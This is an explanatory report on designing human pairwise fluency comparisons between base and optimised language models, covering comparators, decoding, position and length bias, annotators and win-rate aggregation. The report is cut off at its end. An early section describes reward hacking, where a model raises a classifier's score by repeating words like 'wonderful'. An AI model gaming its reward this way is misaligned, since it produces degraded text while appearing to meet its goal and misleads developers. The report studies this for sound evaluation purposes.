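# Human pairwise judgements of text fluency: testing whether optimisation makes a language model's writing worse

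## What it means to ask whether optimisation has made text less fluent

A language model is a computer program that writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. In pretraining, engineers first adjust the model until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text, most of it by human writers. The model learns grammar, idiom and punctuation in this phase. Engineers then usually adjust it again to do better on some goal, such as politeness, low toxicity or correct answers to mathematical problems. Optimisation here means this later adjustment, which can make the writing worse. A common check is to show people pairs of texts, one from before optimisation and one from after, and ask which reads better.

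The base model is the model before optimisation, and the optimised model is the model after it. Many researchers use "base" only for a model fresh from pretraining, but here it can also mean a model already trained to follow instructions. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), engineers who measure how far a model has drifted most often measure from such an instruction-tuned model. A finding of no loss in fluency is relative to the model a study started from, so the study has to identify that model.

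### How optimisation works and why the prose can suffer

Much optimisation uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes text, something scores it, and an algorithm changes the model to make high-scoring text more probable. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues did this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Paid workers read the opening of a passage and picked the best of four continuations. The researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks, and then trained GPT-2 against its scores. After 5,000 picks, people preferred the optimised model's continuations to the starting model's 86% of the time. They were choosing on style (positive sentiment or vivid description), so the figure measures how well the model achieved that style and doesn't show whether its text became less fluent.

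The score can also come from another language model that grades each answer, as in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2025), or from a simple rule. *DAPO* (2025), a method for training models to reason, gives +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else.

Direct preference optimisation, the best-known form of preference tuning, trains the model directly on pairs of texts in which people have marked the better one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that part of the motive was to replace the loop of sampling, scoring and updating with something closer to ordinary supervised training on the same data.

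Steering intervenes while the model generates text and leaves its parameters unchanged. The simplest version is a filter that discards unacceptable texts and samples again; more elaborate versions shift word probabilities during generation. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat steering and training as two ways of approximating the same target. They also observe that a target which only excludes unacceptable texts keeps all the others in their original proportions, so a plain filter, unlike other methods, has no built-in tendency to degrade the language.

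Optimisation can make text less fluent mainly because the reward is a proxy. Developers want good text, but they optimise a score that only usually rises when text is good. Suppose the goal is a cheerful tone and the score comes from a classifier trained on product reviews. In ordinary reviews, the word "wonderful" is a fair sign of cheerfulness. "Wonderful" repeated twenty times is unlike anything in the classifier's training data, yet it may score higher than any sensible sentence, and reinforcement learning will move the model towards it if nothing holds the model back. The model then raises its reward by producing text unlike what it learned in pretraining, and the score is no longer a reliable measure of cheerfulness for such text.

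Korbak and colleagues add an argument that does not depend on the reward being a faulty proxy. If the only aim is the highest expected reward, the best possible model puts all its probability on the top-scoring text, or on a few texts that share the top score, because any probability on other texts lowers the expected reward. They call this distribution collapse, and they cite work on translation, summarisation, dialogue and other tasks in which it appeared as reduced fluency and diversity. The argument describes the endpoint of unlimited training, and real training stops well short of that. It also predicts a loss of variety more directly than a loss of fluency, since under a perfect reward the one remaining text might be beautifully written.

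The training examples can also make a model's text less fluent. Samuel and colleagues trained a Norwegian model on machine-translated answers, and its Norwegian became slightly less natural. When they trained the same model by reinforcement learning on its own answers, an automatic fluency score held steady after the first 50 training steps. Optimisation therefore need not reduce fluency, and whether it did has to be tested in each case.

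### The usual brake

To stop a model from wandering too far, developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{optimised}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the text that the model writes in reply, $r$ the reward, and each $\pi$ the set of probabilities that a model assigns to possible texts. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the optimised model's probabilities have moved from the base model's, and is zero when the two are identical. The coefficient β sets the price of moving.

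Korbak and colleagues give the exact solution. The best model under this objective takes the base model's probability for each text, multiplies it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. To see the effect of β, suppose a plain sentence has reward 1, a string of superlatives has reward 3, and the base model writes the plain sentence 100 times as often. With β = 1, the extra reward multiplies the odds of the superlatives by $e^{2}$, about 7.4, so the plain sentence is still about 13 times as likely. If β falls to 0.25 and nothing else changes, the multiplier is $e^{8}$, nearly 3,000, and the superlatives become about 30 times as likely as the plain sentence.

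The penalty protects fluency only indirectly. The base model writes mostly fluent text, so staying near it tends to keep the text fluent, but the formula has no term for fluency and penalises even a good sentence if its style is far from the base model's. The penalty also does not correct a faulty reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as a last-resort hedge, which limits the damage that a faulty reward can do.

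Some developers have dropped the penalty. The *DAPO* recipe omits it on the ground that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. In *Magistral* (2025), the French company Mistral AI reports removing it for a similar reason, and because keeping a copy of the starting model in memory took more computation than the company thought was justified. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), by contrast, the penalty made long training runs more stable and guarded against spurious rewards. All three concern training for reasoning, so the dispute is mainly about stability and problem-solving, not how the prose reads. Still, a recent model may have been trained without the penalty.

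### What counts as fluency

Samuel and colleagues define fluency as the quality that makes a text natural, grammatical and easy to read, as though a native speaker had written it, and they distinguish it from factual accuracy. Fluency has the same meaning in the rest of this report, so a text can be fluent even if it is false, useless or off topic.

This report needs to define fluency because the field has never settled on a definition. In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) reviewed 165 papers on text generation and found 478 evaluations of some quality. The papers used 204 different names for what they measured, which the reviewers reduced to 71 distinct qualities, and gave no definition in 279 of the 478 cases. Among the chatbot studies collected in *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021), one defines fluency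 as smooth and grammatical sentences, another as the quality of phrasing compared with a native speaker's, and another as how likely it is that a human wrote the reply. These definitions can give different answers, because a reader may suspect that a machine wrote a paragraph precisely because it is flawless.

Fluency is easy to confuse with adequacy, coherence and overall preference. Adequacy, a term from the evaluation of translation, is how much of the required meaning a text conveys. Coherence is how well the sentences fit together. In one set of definitions, reproduced in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024), fluency is the quality of individual sentences and coherence is the quality of all of them collectively. Overall preference is which text people choose when asked only which is better, on any grounds they like.

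Suppose someone asks at what temperature water boils at sea level. One model writes, "At sea level, water boils at 50 degrees Celsius, which is why a kettle needs only a moment." Another writes, "It is at 100 of Celsius degrees that the water, in the level of sea, it boils." A person comparing fluency should choose the first answer, even though it is wrong. A person asked for an overall preference might well choose the second because it is correct, despite being clumsy.

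Overall preference is therefore a poor measure of fluency. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of people rate the overall quality of model outputs and another group mark specific errors in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Grammar and spelling errors had no measurable effect on it, which the researchers attributed to their appearing in fewer than 1% of outputs. When models write this well, an overall score is almost no help in detecting a small change in fluency.

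Asking about one quality by name helps, though people do not separate qualities cleanly. Hosking and colleagues included some answers that belonged to a different question. Annotators correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but their bad impression also led them to mark the answers as more factually wrong and more self-contradictory, even though pairing an answer with the wrong question does not affect its accuracy or consistency.

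### Why people, and why comparisons

Asking people is slow and expensive, and researchers increasingly ask another language model instead. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,334 papers on text generation. Between 2020 and 2025, the share with a human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%, while the share that used a language model as judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. The model judges agreed moderately well with people on overall quality, but for fluency the median correlation was near or below 0.4, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That estimate comes from a hand-checked subset of 70 papers and the values vary widely, so it is a reason for caution about model judges in general but doesn't show how well any particular one performs. Some automatic scorers do better, but finding out which ones requires human judgements. Those judgements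 are the standard any substitute has to match, because fluency is partly a matter of how a text strikes its readers.

People can give that judgement as a score or as a choice. Scoring has been more common. Howcroft and colleagues counted 207 evaluations that scored outputs one at a time and 72 that compared them. But some people score more strictly than others, and one person's standard may shift over an afternoon. Ziegler and colleagues found in early trials that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that in tests on artificial tasks comparisons were almost as useful. Choosing between two texts removes the effect of a judge's strictness, but it doesn't record how much better the chosen text is. The evidence doesn't all favour comparison, either. Hosking and colleagues showed outputs side by side but had them scored separately, because earlier research had found that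 annotators agreed most that way.

### The basic terms, and three different questions

The Norwegian study illustrates the terms used here. Samuel and colleagues gave 100 prompts to three models and paired the models' answers in every combination. Each prompt with its two texts is an item, so the study has 300 items. Five native speakers assessed every item, choosing the more fluent text or calling the two equal. Each such answer is a judgement, so the study has 1,500 judgements. A tie is a comparison without a winner, either because an annotator answers "equal" or because the votes of several annotators balance. The win rate is the share of comparisons that a model wins, under a stated rule for ties. In this study, a model earned one point for an item if more annotators preferred its text and half a point for a tie. Under that rule, the model trained with reinforcement learning had a win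 rate of 67.5% against the model trained on translations. Both models had been optimised, so this figure compares two kinds of training but does not show whether either model became less fluent than their common starting point.

A win rate other than 50% may be due to chance. The null hypothesis is that there is no real difference between the models, so each is equally likely to win any item that has a winner. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as lopsided as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. If one model wins 60 of 100 items and the other wins 40, the p-value is about 0.057, which means that two equally fluent models would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction, in about one in 18 such studies.

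A study can test whether the base and optimised models differ in fluency, estimate how large the difference is, or test whether it can rule out a loss big enough to matter. People often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to the others. Suppose the base model wins 52 of 100 comparisons, with no ties and independent judgements. The p-value is about 0.76, so the study has detected no difference. But the 95% confidence interval for the base model's true win rate runs from roughly 42% to 62%. At the upper end, readers would prefer the base model in about six comparisons out of ten, so the study has not shown that optimisation preserved fluency.

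If the base model instead wins 5,200 of 10,000 comparisons, the win rate is the same, but the p-value is below 0.0001 and the interval narrows to between 51% and 53%. The difference is real but small. To say whether it matters, the researchers need a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest loss they would still call unimportant, and they have to fix it before they see the data. If they had decided to tolerate a win rate of up to 55% for the base model, the large study would have found a real loss of fluency but ruled out one large enough to matter. The small study, which found no difference, could not have ruled out a loss that large.

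## Choosing the texts, the question and the annotators

A larger sample narrows the confidence interval around a win rate but doesn't remove bias. If annotators choose the base model's texts because they are longer or always appear on the left, the win rate doesn't measure fluency, however many judgements researchers collect. Researchers have to rule out such causes when they design the comparison, starting with the choice of model to compare against.

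### The comparator

A raw pretrained model continues text. Given the request "Describe the Eurovision Song Contest", it may write a second request or the middle of a web page, because either could follow such a line in its training data. Annotators who see this next to a proper answer will mostly choose the answer, so the optimised model will win without the annotators having compared fluency.

An optimised model should usually be compared with the checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, from just before the optimisation. Suppose developers train a pretrained model on example conversations and then apply reinforcement learning. To find out what the reinforcement learning did to the prose, they should compare the final model with the copy they saved after the training on conversations. Comparing it with the pretrained model would measure both stages together, and a loss in one could cancel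 a gain in the other. For steering, the comparison is with the same model with the steering switched off.

Even the preceding checkpoint can lose a comparison for a reason unrelated to fluency. Samuel and colleagues taught their Norwegian model to converse using 1,000 English examples just before reinforcement learning, and before that final stage it often answered short Norwegian prompts in English. Its automatic fluency score was 87.5%, against about 93% once the reinforcement learning had settled. The researchers attributed the difference to the English answers, not to clumsy Norwegian, but anyone who saw only the scores would conclude that reinforcement learning had improved the model's prose. Reading a few dozen of the comparator's outputs before collecting any judgements would reveal a problem like this.

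When the question concerns everything that happened after pretraining, the pretrained model is the right comparator and the task has to suit it. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave pretrained models and their post-trained counterparts the same human-written openings of essays, stories and news articles to continue, and filtered out degenerate continuations by the pretrained models. They were testing whether post-training makes text easier for AI detectors to recognise, and the filter made that test stricter. In a fluency study, the same filter would favour the pretrained model, because it would remove disfluent text from that model's output only.

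Giving both models the same task can also put the optimised model at a disadvantage. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) used one prompt format for both kinds of model. The researchers acknowledge that this could be unfair to instruction-tuned models, which expect a question in a particular layout, so they retested 21 of those models in their own formats. In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026), pretrained models received a statement to complete and tuned models a direct question. Each model then works in a familiar format, but differences in the outputs may come from the different inputs. Comparing the optimised model with the checkpoint just before optimisation mostly avoids this problem, since both normally expect the same format.

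### Prompts and decoding

A win rate measured on one kind of prompt may not hold for others. Samuel and colleagues chose the prompts with the longest reference answers in a Norwegian collection, so that annotators would have enough text to judge. This choice is sensible, but it limits the result to prompts that call for long answers. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, compared stories by several versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and dropped every story prompt that contained a question mark. In trial runs, prompts ending in a question had sometimes produced opinion essays, which confused the annotators.

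Neither of these rules depends on which model writes better. But if researchers choose or replace prompts after seeing the outputs, they can drop, perhaps without noticing, the prompts on which their own model did badly. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) added 30 pairs of texts to an initial 20, selecting them to balance genres and model families without using any quality score. A simpler method is to draw the prompts at random from a named collection, leaving out any that the optimised model has trained on, and to save the list before generating any text.

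Decoding settings determine how a program picks words from a model's probabilities. The most important is the temperature $T$. The program raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose a model gives a natural word a probability of 0.9 and a clumsy one 0.1. At $T=1$, it writes the clumsy word one time in ten. At $T=0.5$, the odds against the clumsy word rise from 9:1 to 81:1, so it appears about once in 82 times. Another setting, top-p, keeps only the most probable words, adding them in order until their probabilities reach a total of $p$. Samuel and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5 and a top-p of 0.9 for all their models. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky used a temperature of 0.9 and a top-p of 1, which discards nothing.

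If the two models ran at different temperatures, annotators would partly be comparing temperatures. Matching the settings prevents this, but the result may still depend on which settings the researchers choose. Optimisation can concentrate a model's probabilities on fewer words, so that lowering the temperature helps it less. The base model might then lose clearly at $T=1$ but tie at $T=0.5$. A study should use the settings that the model's users will encounter and, if the budget allows, repeat part of the comparison at others. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026), which compares the two kinds of model on mathematics and other benchmarks, recommends reporting the settings because results may depend on them.

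Each model can write one text per prompt or several. Suppose a study can afford $N$ comparisons and spends $m$ of them on each prompt, with fresh texts every time. The variance of the estimated win rate is then roughly

$$\frac{m\,\sigma_p^2+\sigma_s^2}{N}$$

where $\sigma_p^2$ measures how much the models' chances of winning vary from prompt to prompt, and $\sigma_s^2$ how much the result varies between texts for the same prompt. The first term grows with $m$, so a new prompt is worth more than another pair of texts for an old one. Several texts per prompt make sense when suitable prompts are scarce. In either case the researchers should take the texts as they come, because regenerating a bad one hides the failures that the study is meant to count.

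### How the pair appears to the annotator

People tend to choose the longer of two texts. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for testing language models as judges, human annotators chose the longer response in 60.2% of comparisons. Longer responses also differ in content, so length alone may not explain this figure. For fluency, length could have the opposite effect, since a longer text has more room for errors.

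Ethayarajh and Jurafsky dealt with length by cutting the human-written stories, to the nearest whole sentence, until none was longer than the longest machine-written story for the same prompt. Anand and colleagues kept only machine continuations within 20% of the length of the human original. However, cutting a text may remove the part where the model's rambling is worst. Filtering by length discards items, and if optimisation has doubled the usual length of an answer, those that remain are unusual. For fluency, it is generally better to leave the texts whole, tell annotators to disregard length, and check afterwards whether the result also holds among pairs of similar length.

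Formatting can distort judgements in a similar way. Annotators in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) read responses in raw Markdown, with asterisks and hash signs where a chat window would show bold type and headings. They were told to judge content, not presentation. If an optimised model uses more headings than its base model, its text will look cluttered in raw Markdown even when its sentences are just as good. Researchers can avoid this by rendering the Markdown in both texts or removing it from both.

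Annotators should not know which model wrote which text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises research on labelling, including 13 preregistered experiments, with more than 3,000 participants in all, in which people trusted work less once they learned that AI was involved. In *Know Your Author* (2026), however, labelling short stories as AI-written did not reliably change the average rating, though readers with a negative view of AI were less willing to recommend the labelled stories. These studies contrast machines with people, whereas both texts in a before-and-after comparison come from machines. Still, an annotator who knows that one text comes from an "improved" model may look for improvement, and hiding the names takes little effort. Annotators may still recognise an optimised model by its habits, such as opening every answer with a compliment. Asking them at the end whether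 they noticed two distinct writers gives some idea of how well the concealment worked.

Finally, the order of the texts may affect which one annotators choose. In 2009 the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange began listing equally scored answers in random order instead of from oldest to newest. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) used this change to show that an older answer was up to 30% more likely to be chosen when it was listed first than when the order was random. With only two texts, the effect seems smaller and less consistent. Annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset for training reward models, favoured the second response by 5.1 percentage points, possibly because stronger models had written more of the second responses. Students comparing projects in *Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment* (2022) showed no significant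 preference for the first or the last project they had seen.

Even a small preference for the left or right position biases the comparison if one model's text always appears on the same side. Suppose two models are equally fluent and annotators choose the left-hand text 55% of the time. If the optimised model is on the left in a share $f$ of the items, its expected win rate is $0.5+0.05(2f-1)$. With $f=1$ it wins 55%, and a large study would show a clear but false gain in fluency. Tossing a coin for each item brings $f$ close to a half, and putting each model on the left in exactly half of the items removes the bias. If several people judge the same item, some can also see it in one order and some in the other.

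To measure position bias, *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) showed people 15 pairs of texts and then the same pairs with the sides swapped. Someone who guesses will pick the same side twice for half the pairs on average, so the bias is better measured by how much more often people choose left twice than right twice.

### The wording of the question

Some instructions make it impossible to recover fluency judgements from the answers. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025), annotators gave each response a single quality score from 1 to 5, based on fluency, relevance and substance, in that order of importance. A clumsy but useful answer and a smooth but empty one could both score 3, and later analysis of the scores can't distinguish the two. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025)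 tested quality and style in separate tasks. For quality, readers saw only a pair of excerpts and chose the one that was better written overall. For style, they also saw a passage by the author whom both excerpts imitated. Asking which excerpt is "better written" comes closer to measuring fluency than asking which is "better", but readers can still reward an original image or a well-paced scene.

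Researchers studying fluency should therefore ask annotators which text is more fluent and define the word, including what it excludes. Otherwise, annotators will each decide for themselves whether a false sentence can be fluent. Belz and Kow, in *Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation* (2010), gave such a definition for texts that refer repeatedly to the same people. They explained that a reference should read well, but that it could be perfectly clear without being fluent. The Norwegian guidelines likewise list accuracy, completeness, creativity and length as things to ignore.

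Researchers also have to decide whether annotators see the prompt. Annotators who don't see it can't tell whether slang or an old-fashioned style was what the user wanted, but the halo effect found by Hosking and colleagues suggests that some who do see it will mark down a fluent text for not doing what the prompt asked. Showing the prompt and telling annotators to use it only for context is a reasonable compromise, and hiding it for a random subset of items would test whether seeing it changes their judgements.

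The remaining decision is whether annotators can answer "equal". A forced choice works well when one text is known to be worse, as in *QFrBLiMP* (2025), a test of Quebec French in which annotators chose between a grammatical sentence and a nearly identical ungrammatical one. But when the texts come from a model before and after light training, many pairs may not differ in fluency. If annotators must pick one anyway, their answer is random, and the study doesn't record that they saw no difference.

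People often prefer one of two texts that receive the same rating. In the *HelpSteer2-Preference* data, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores. Annotators also differ in how readily they call a tie. Among the expert judges of visual quality in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), the share of ties ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* interprets this as evidence that too many ties obscure real differences, but judges who are worse at seeing differences would produce the same pattern. It seems best to offer "equal" as an option and instruct annotators to choose it only when a second reading reveals no difference.

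### The annotators

If fluent text is text that a native speaker might have written, the annotators should be native speakers. The annotators in the Norwegian study were master's students paid 236 kroner an hour. Before the main work, they practised on ten examples and met to discuss their disagreements. Each then took 15 to 20 hours to judge 300 pairs, or three to four minutes a pair. The 1,500 judgements therefore cost between about 17,700 and 23,600 kroner in wages. The twelve annotators of *QFrBLiMP* prepared similarly, with a briefing and 15 practice items.

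It is less clear how much expertise matters. Belz and Kow cite earlier work on marine weather forecasts in which the ratings of master mariners and lay people correlated at 0.845. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* used three readers with creative-writing degrees and about twenty college-educated general readers for each pair. Trained readers are more likely to notice slight awkwardness, while general readers better represent the people who will use the model. A study that claims no loss of fluency needs annotators who would have noticed one, which is a reason to train them even if they are not experts.

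Crowdworkers are cheaper and quicker to recruit, but researchers know less about how carefully they read. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky hired 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, all in the United States and with a high approval rate for past work. They paid $5 for about 20 minutes and excluded ten people who were not native speakers or had taken part more than once. In a second experiment, on computer-generated images, they also excluded people whose answers contradicted each other. This left 29 of 60 people and increased the measured effect. Researchers have to fix such a rule in advance, because otherwise they can choose whichever rule gives the result they want.

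A good attention check has an answer that does not depend on taste. For example, annotators can compare a text with a copy that has several grammatical errors added. Agreement with other annotators is a bad check. The instructions on Mechanical Turk warned that the researchers would reject work if its answers were "unusually different from other survey respondents". Workers who fear losing payment then have a reason to guess what others will choose, which makes the judgements agree more without making them more accurate. Researchers now also need to check whether workers have passed the task to a chatbot. In the study of copyrighted books, readers explained their choices, and the researchers screened out explanations that appeared to be AI-generated.

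### Ratings against comparisons

Belz and Kow tested whether comparisons work better than scores. They ran three pairs of experiments. In one experiment of each pair, people rated texts singly. In the other, they saw two texts and moved a slider towards the better one, further for a stronger preference. The texts were Wikipedia introductions in which a system had chosen how to refer to people, wind forecasts for offshore oil rigs, and short descriptions of furniture and faces. The systems date from 2010 or earlier and have little in common with current language models, so the findings bear on the methods of judging.

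Each cell of the table gives the result for the rating version first. A trial is one person's judgement of one text or one pair. Kendall's W measures how similarly people rank the systems, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). The last column is the number of pairs of systems with a statistically significant difference between them.

| Texts | Criterion | Trials | Kendall's W | Significant differences |
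|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia references | Fluency | 300 / 300 | 0.760 / 0.725 | 27 / 24 of 45 |
| Wikipedia references | Clarity | 300 / 300 | 0.543 / 0.717 | 19 / 26 of 45 |
| Wind forecasts | Readability | 484 / 1,210 | 0.533 / 0.542 | 23 / 32 of 55 |
| Wind forecasts | Clarity | 484 / 1,210 | 0.497 / 0.626 | 24 / 34 of 55 |
| Descriptions | Fluency | 896 / 3,136 | 0.676 / 0.654 | 15 / 22 of 28 |
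| Descriptions | Clarity | 896 / 3,136 | 0.471 / 0.573 | 7 / 19 of 28 |

Belz and Kow conclude that comparisons generally do better than ratings, and the table supports this for clarity in all three experiments. For fluency and readability, agreement hardly differed between the two methods. Comparisons found more significant differences in the forecasts and the descriptions, but they used 2.5 and 3.5 times as many trials, and more trials reveal more differences under any method. In the one experiment with equal numbers of trials, ratings did slightly better on fluency, though Belz and Kow point out that comparisons may have been at a disadvantage because every system was compared only with the human original. The results are good evidence for using comparisons to judge clarity, but weak evidence for using them to judge fluency.

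The furniture and faces experiment confirms that comparing texts removes differences in strictness between annotators. When people rated the texts, the fluency scores varied about as much with the person judging as with the system that wrote the text, because people used the unmarked scale in very different ways. When people compared texts instead, the system had by far the larger effect. A study of only two models can get much of this benefit from ratings if the same person scores both texts and the analysis uses only the difference between the scores, since a strict annotator is strict with both.

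Ethayarajh and Jurafsky raise a more basic objection to averaged ratings. Averaging assumes that the steps on a five-point scale are equal, but the step from 1 to 2 may not mean as much to an annotator as the step from 4 to 5. Rounding can even reverse a preference. Suppose an annotator values each text on a continuous scale from 0 to 5, then rounds up to the next whole number to give a rating. The annotator values all of model X's texts at 4.0 and rates them 4. Half of model Y's texts are valued at 3.1 and rated 4, and the other half are valued at 4.1 and rated 5. The annotator values X's texts more on average (4.0 against 3.6) but gives Y's the higher average rating (4.5 against 4.0).

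In their alternative, system-level probabilistic assessment, annotators judge the writers rather than single texts. Each of the 90 remaining annotators read five stories by each of five writers, a human and four versions of GPT-3 (ada, babbage, curie and davinci, from smallest to largest). The annotators then estimated, from 0 to 100, the chance that one writer was better than another. They also rated the first story by each writer from 1 to 5. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky expected each model to beat the next smaller one, the human to beat ada, and no difference between the human and davinci.

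The probability estimates matched all five expectations. On average, people gave babbage a 69% chance of being better than ada, curie a 63% chance against babbage, and davinci a 57.5% chance against curie. The ratings matched only two of the expectations. In the ratings, curie had no significant advantage over babbage, nor did davinci over curie, and the human scored below davinci, though that difference was significant only at the lenient 10% level. The ranking of these old models has no bearing on current ones.

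The probability estimates drew on five stories per writer and the ratings on only one, so part of the estimates' advantage may come from the extra reading. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky reply that all their tests had statistical power close to 1, so a real difference would almost certainly have shown up. But they calculated power from the effect sizes they observed, and a comparison that misses significance can't have high power at its observed effect size. Annotators were judging coherence, interest and relevance along with fluency. The experiment gives reason to distrust averaged five-point ratings but doesn't establish how much better the alternative is.

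Their argument also applies to pairwise votes. If an optimised model writes slightly more smoothly than its base model on 95 of 100 prompts but falls into endless repetition on the other five, it wins 95% of the votes, yet many people would call the base model the more fluent writer. Asking for an overall estimate lets annotators take such failures into account, but each annotator gives only one answer per pair of models, and that answer doesn't show which texts were responsible. A pairwise study can address the problem more cheaply by having annotators mark any text that has broken down.

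More recent evidence on comparisons is mixed. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators judge the same translations in three ways. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Marking errors in one translation at a time gave 0.22 for Chinese to English and 0.23 for English to German. Choosing the better of two gave 0.24 for both, at about two-thirds of the cost. Marking errors with the two side by side gave the highest agreement, at 0.25 and 0.36. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had the same people rate and compare chatbot responses to 720 prompts. Agreement on which response was better was similar, with a coefficient of 0.38 from ratings and 0.40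 from comparisons.

The strongest recent result for comparisons comes from legal work. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used prompts to produce documents at three intended levels of quality. Lawyers recovered the intended order far better by comparing documents than by scoring them against a detailed list of criteria (a mean rank correlation of 0.91 against 0.15), and comparing took less than half the time. Comparison should help most when quality has many aspects that are hard to list in advance, as in legal work, but fluency is narrower. There is little sign that people agree more about fluency when they compare, so the case for comparing fluency rests on speed and on the ability to separate texts that would both score 5 out of 5.

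### A study to run

The following design would suit a team that has trained an English-language chat model to be less toxic and wants to know whether the training made its prose worse.

| Choice | Specification |
|---|---|
| Comparator | The instruction-tuned checkpoint from which the toxicity training started |
| Prompts | A random draw from a named collection of user requests, without any that the team used in training |
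| Outputs | The first text from each model for each prompt, with the same instructions and length limit and the decoding settings of the finished product |
| Display | Both texts in the same plain layout without model names; each model on the left in half of the items |
| Question | "Which text is more fluent, that is, more grammatical, natural and easy to read? Ignore whether it is true, useful or on topic." |
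| Answers | First, second or equal, and a box to tick for any text that has broken down |
| Annotators | At least three native speakers per item, on hourly pay, who have practised on ten other items and discussed them |
| Checks | A few pairs with planted errors, and a few real pairs that return in reverse order on another day |

Before generating any text, the team should deposit a dated plan in a public registry. The plan should contain the exact versions of both models, the prompts, the decoding settings and the full instructions to annotators. It should also fix everything the team could otherwise adjust after seeing the votes: the number of items and annotators, the rule for excluding an annotator, the treatment of empty or foreign-language outputs, the rule for ties, the statistical test and the non-inferiority margin. The Human Evaluation Datasheet, a standard form completed for *QFrBLiMP*,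 can serve as a template for describing the task. The plan should also state when the team will stop collecting judgements, because a team that checks the votes every day and stops when they look favourable can mistake chance variation for a real effect.

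## Turning judgements into a win rate: ties, majorities and split votes

Researchers have to reduce the judgements from a comparison study to a win rate. There are several defensible ways to do this, and they give different results, but most readers see only the final percentage.

Suppose a team compares a base model with its optimised version on 100 items. Five annotators judge every item, and none ever answers "equal". The table groups the items by how many annotators preferred the base model's text.

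| Annotators preferring the base model | Items | Votes for the base model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100 |
| 4 | 20 | 80 |
| 3 | 17 | 51 |
| 2 | 15 | 30 |
| 1 | 14 | 14 |
| 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 275 |

If the team pools the votes, the base model wins 275 of 500, or 55%. If it gives each item a majority label, the answer most of that item's annotators gave, the base model wins 57 of 100, or 57%. If it counts only the items where all five annotators agreed, the base model wins 20 of 34, or 59%.

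The pooled rate estimates how often a randomly chosen reader would prefer the base model's text, and the majority rate estimates how often most of a panel of five would prefer it. The unanimous rate excludes the 66 items on which readers disagreed, so it describes only the clearest cases. A significance test is needed to tell whether any of these rates is further from 50% than chance would readily produce.

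### How majorities enlarge a small preference

Suppose each annotator independently prefers the base model's text with probability $p$, and $p$ is the same for every item. With three annotators, all three prefer the base model with probability $p^3$. Exactly two prefer it with probability $3p^2(1-p)$, because any of the three could be the one who disagrees. The probability of a majority for the base model is therefore

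$$p^3+3p^2(1-p)=p^2(3-2p).$$

If $p$ is 0.60, this comes to 0.648 for three annotators, 0.683 for five, about 0.85 for 25 and about 0.98 for 101. Each reader still prefers the base model six times in ten. The figure rises because taking the majority counts a 3–2 vote the same as a 5–0 vote, which discards the losing side's votes. When most readers lean towards the base model, most of the discarded votes are for the optimised one.

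The preference margin δ is $p$ minus one half. When δ is small, taking a majority of three votes multiplies it by about 1.5, and a majority of five by about 1.9. Two studies of the same models can therefore report different win rates just because one used more annotators per item.

The 86% that Ziegler and colleagues reported for vivid description is the share of 1,024 passages for which at least two of three workers picked a continuation by the optimised model. If all the passages were alike and the workers voted independently, the formula implies that a single worker would have picked the optimised model about 76% of the time. That is still a large effect, but the 86% isn't comparable with a percentage of individual votes from another study.

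Majority labels can reverse the pooled result rather than exaggerate it. Suppose three of five annotators prefer the optimised model on 60 items, while all five prefer the base model on the other 40. The base model wins 40% of the majority labels but 64% of the votes. This could happen if optimisation made most texts slightly smoother and the rest much worse.

### One win rate, two kinds of disagreement

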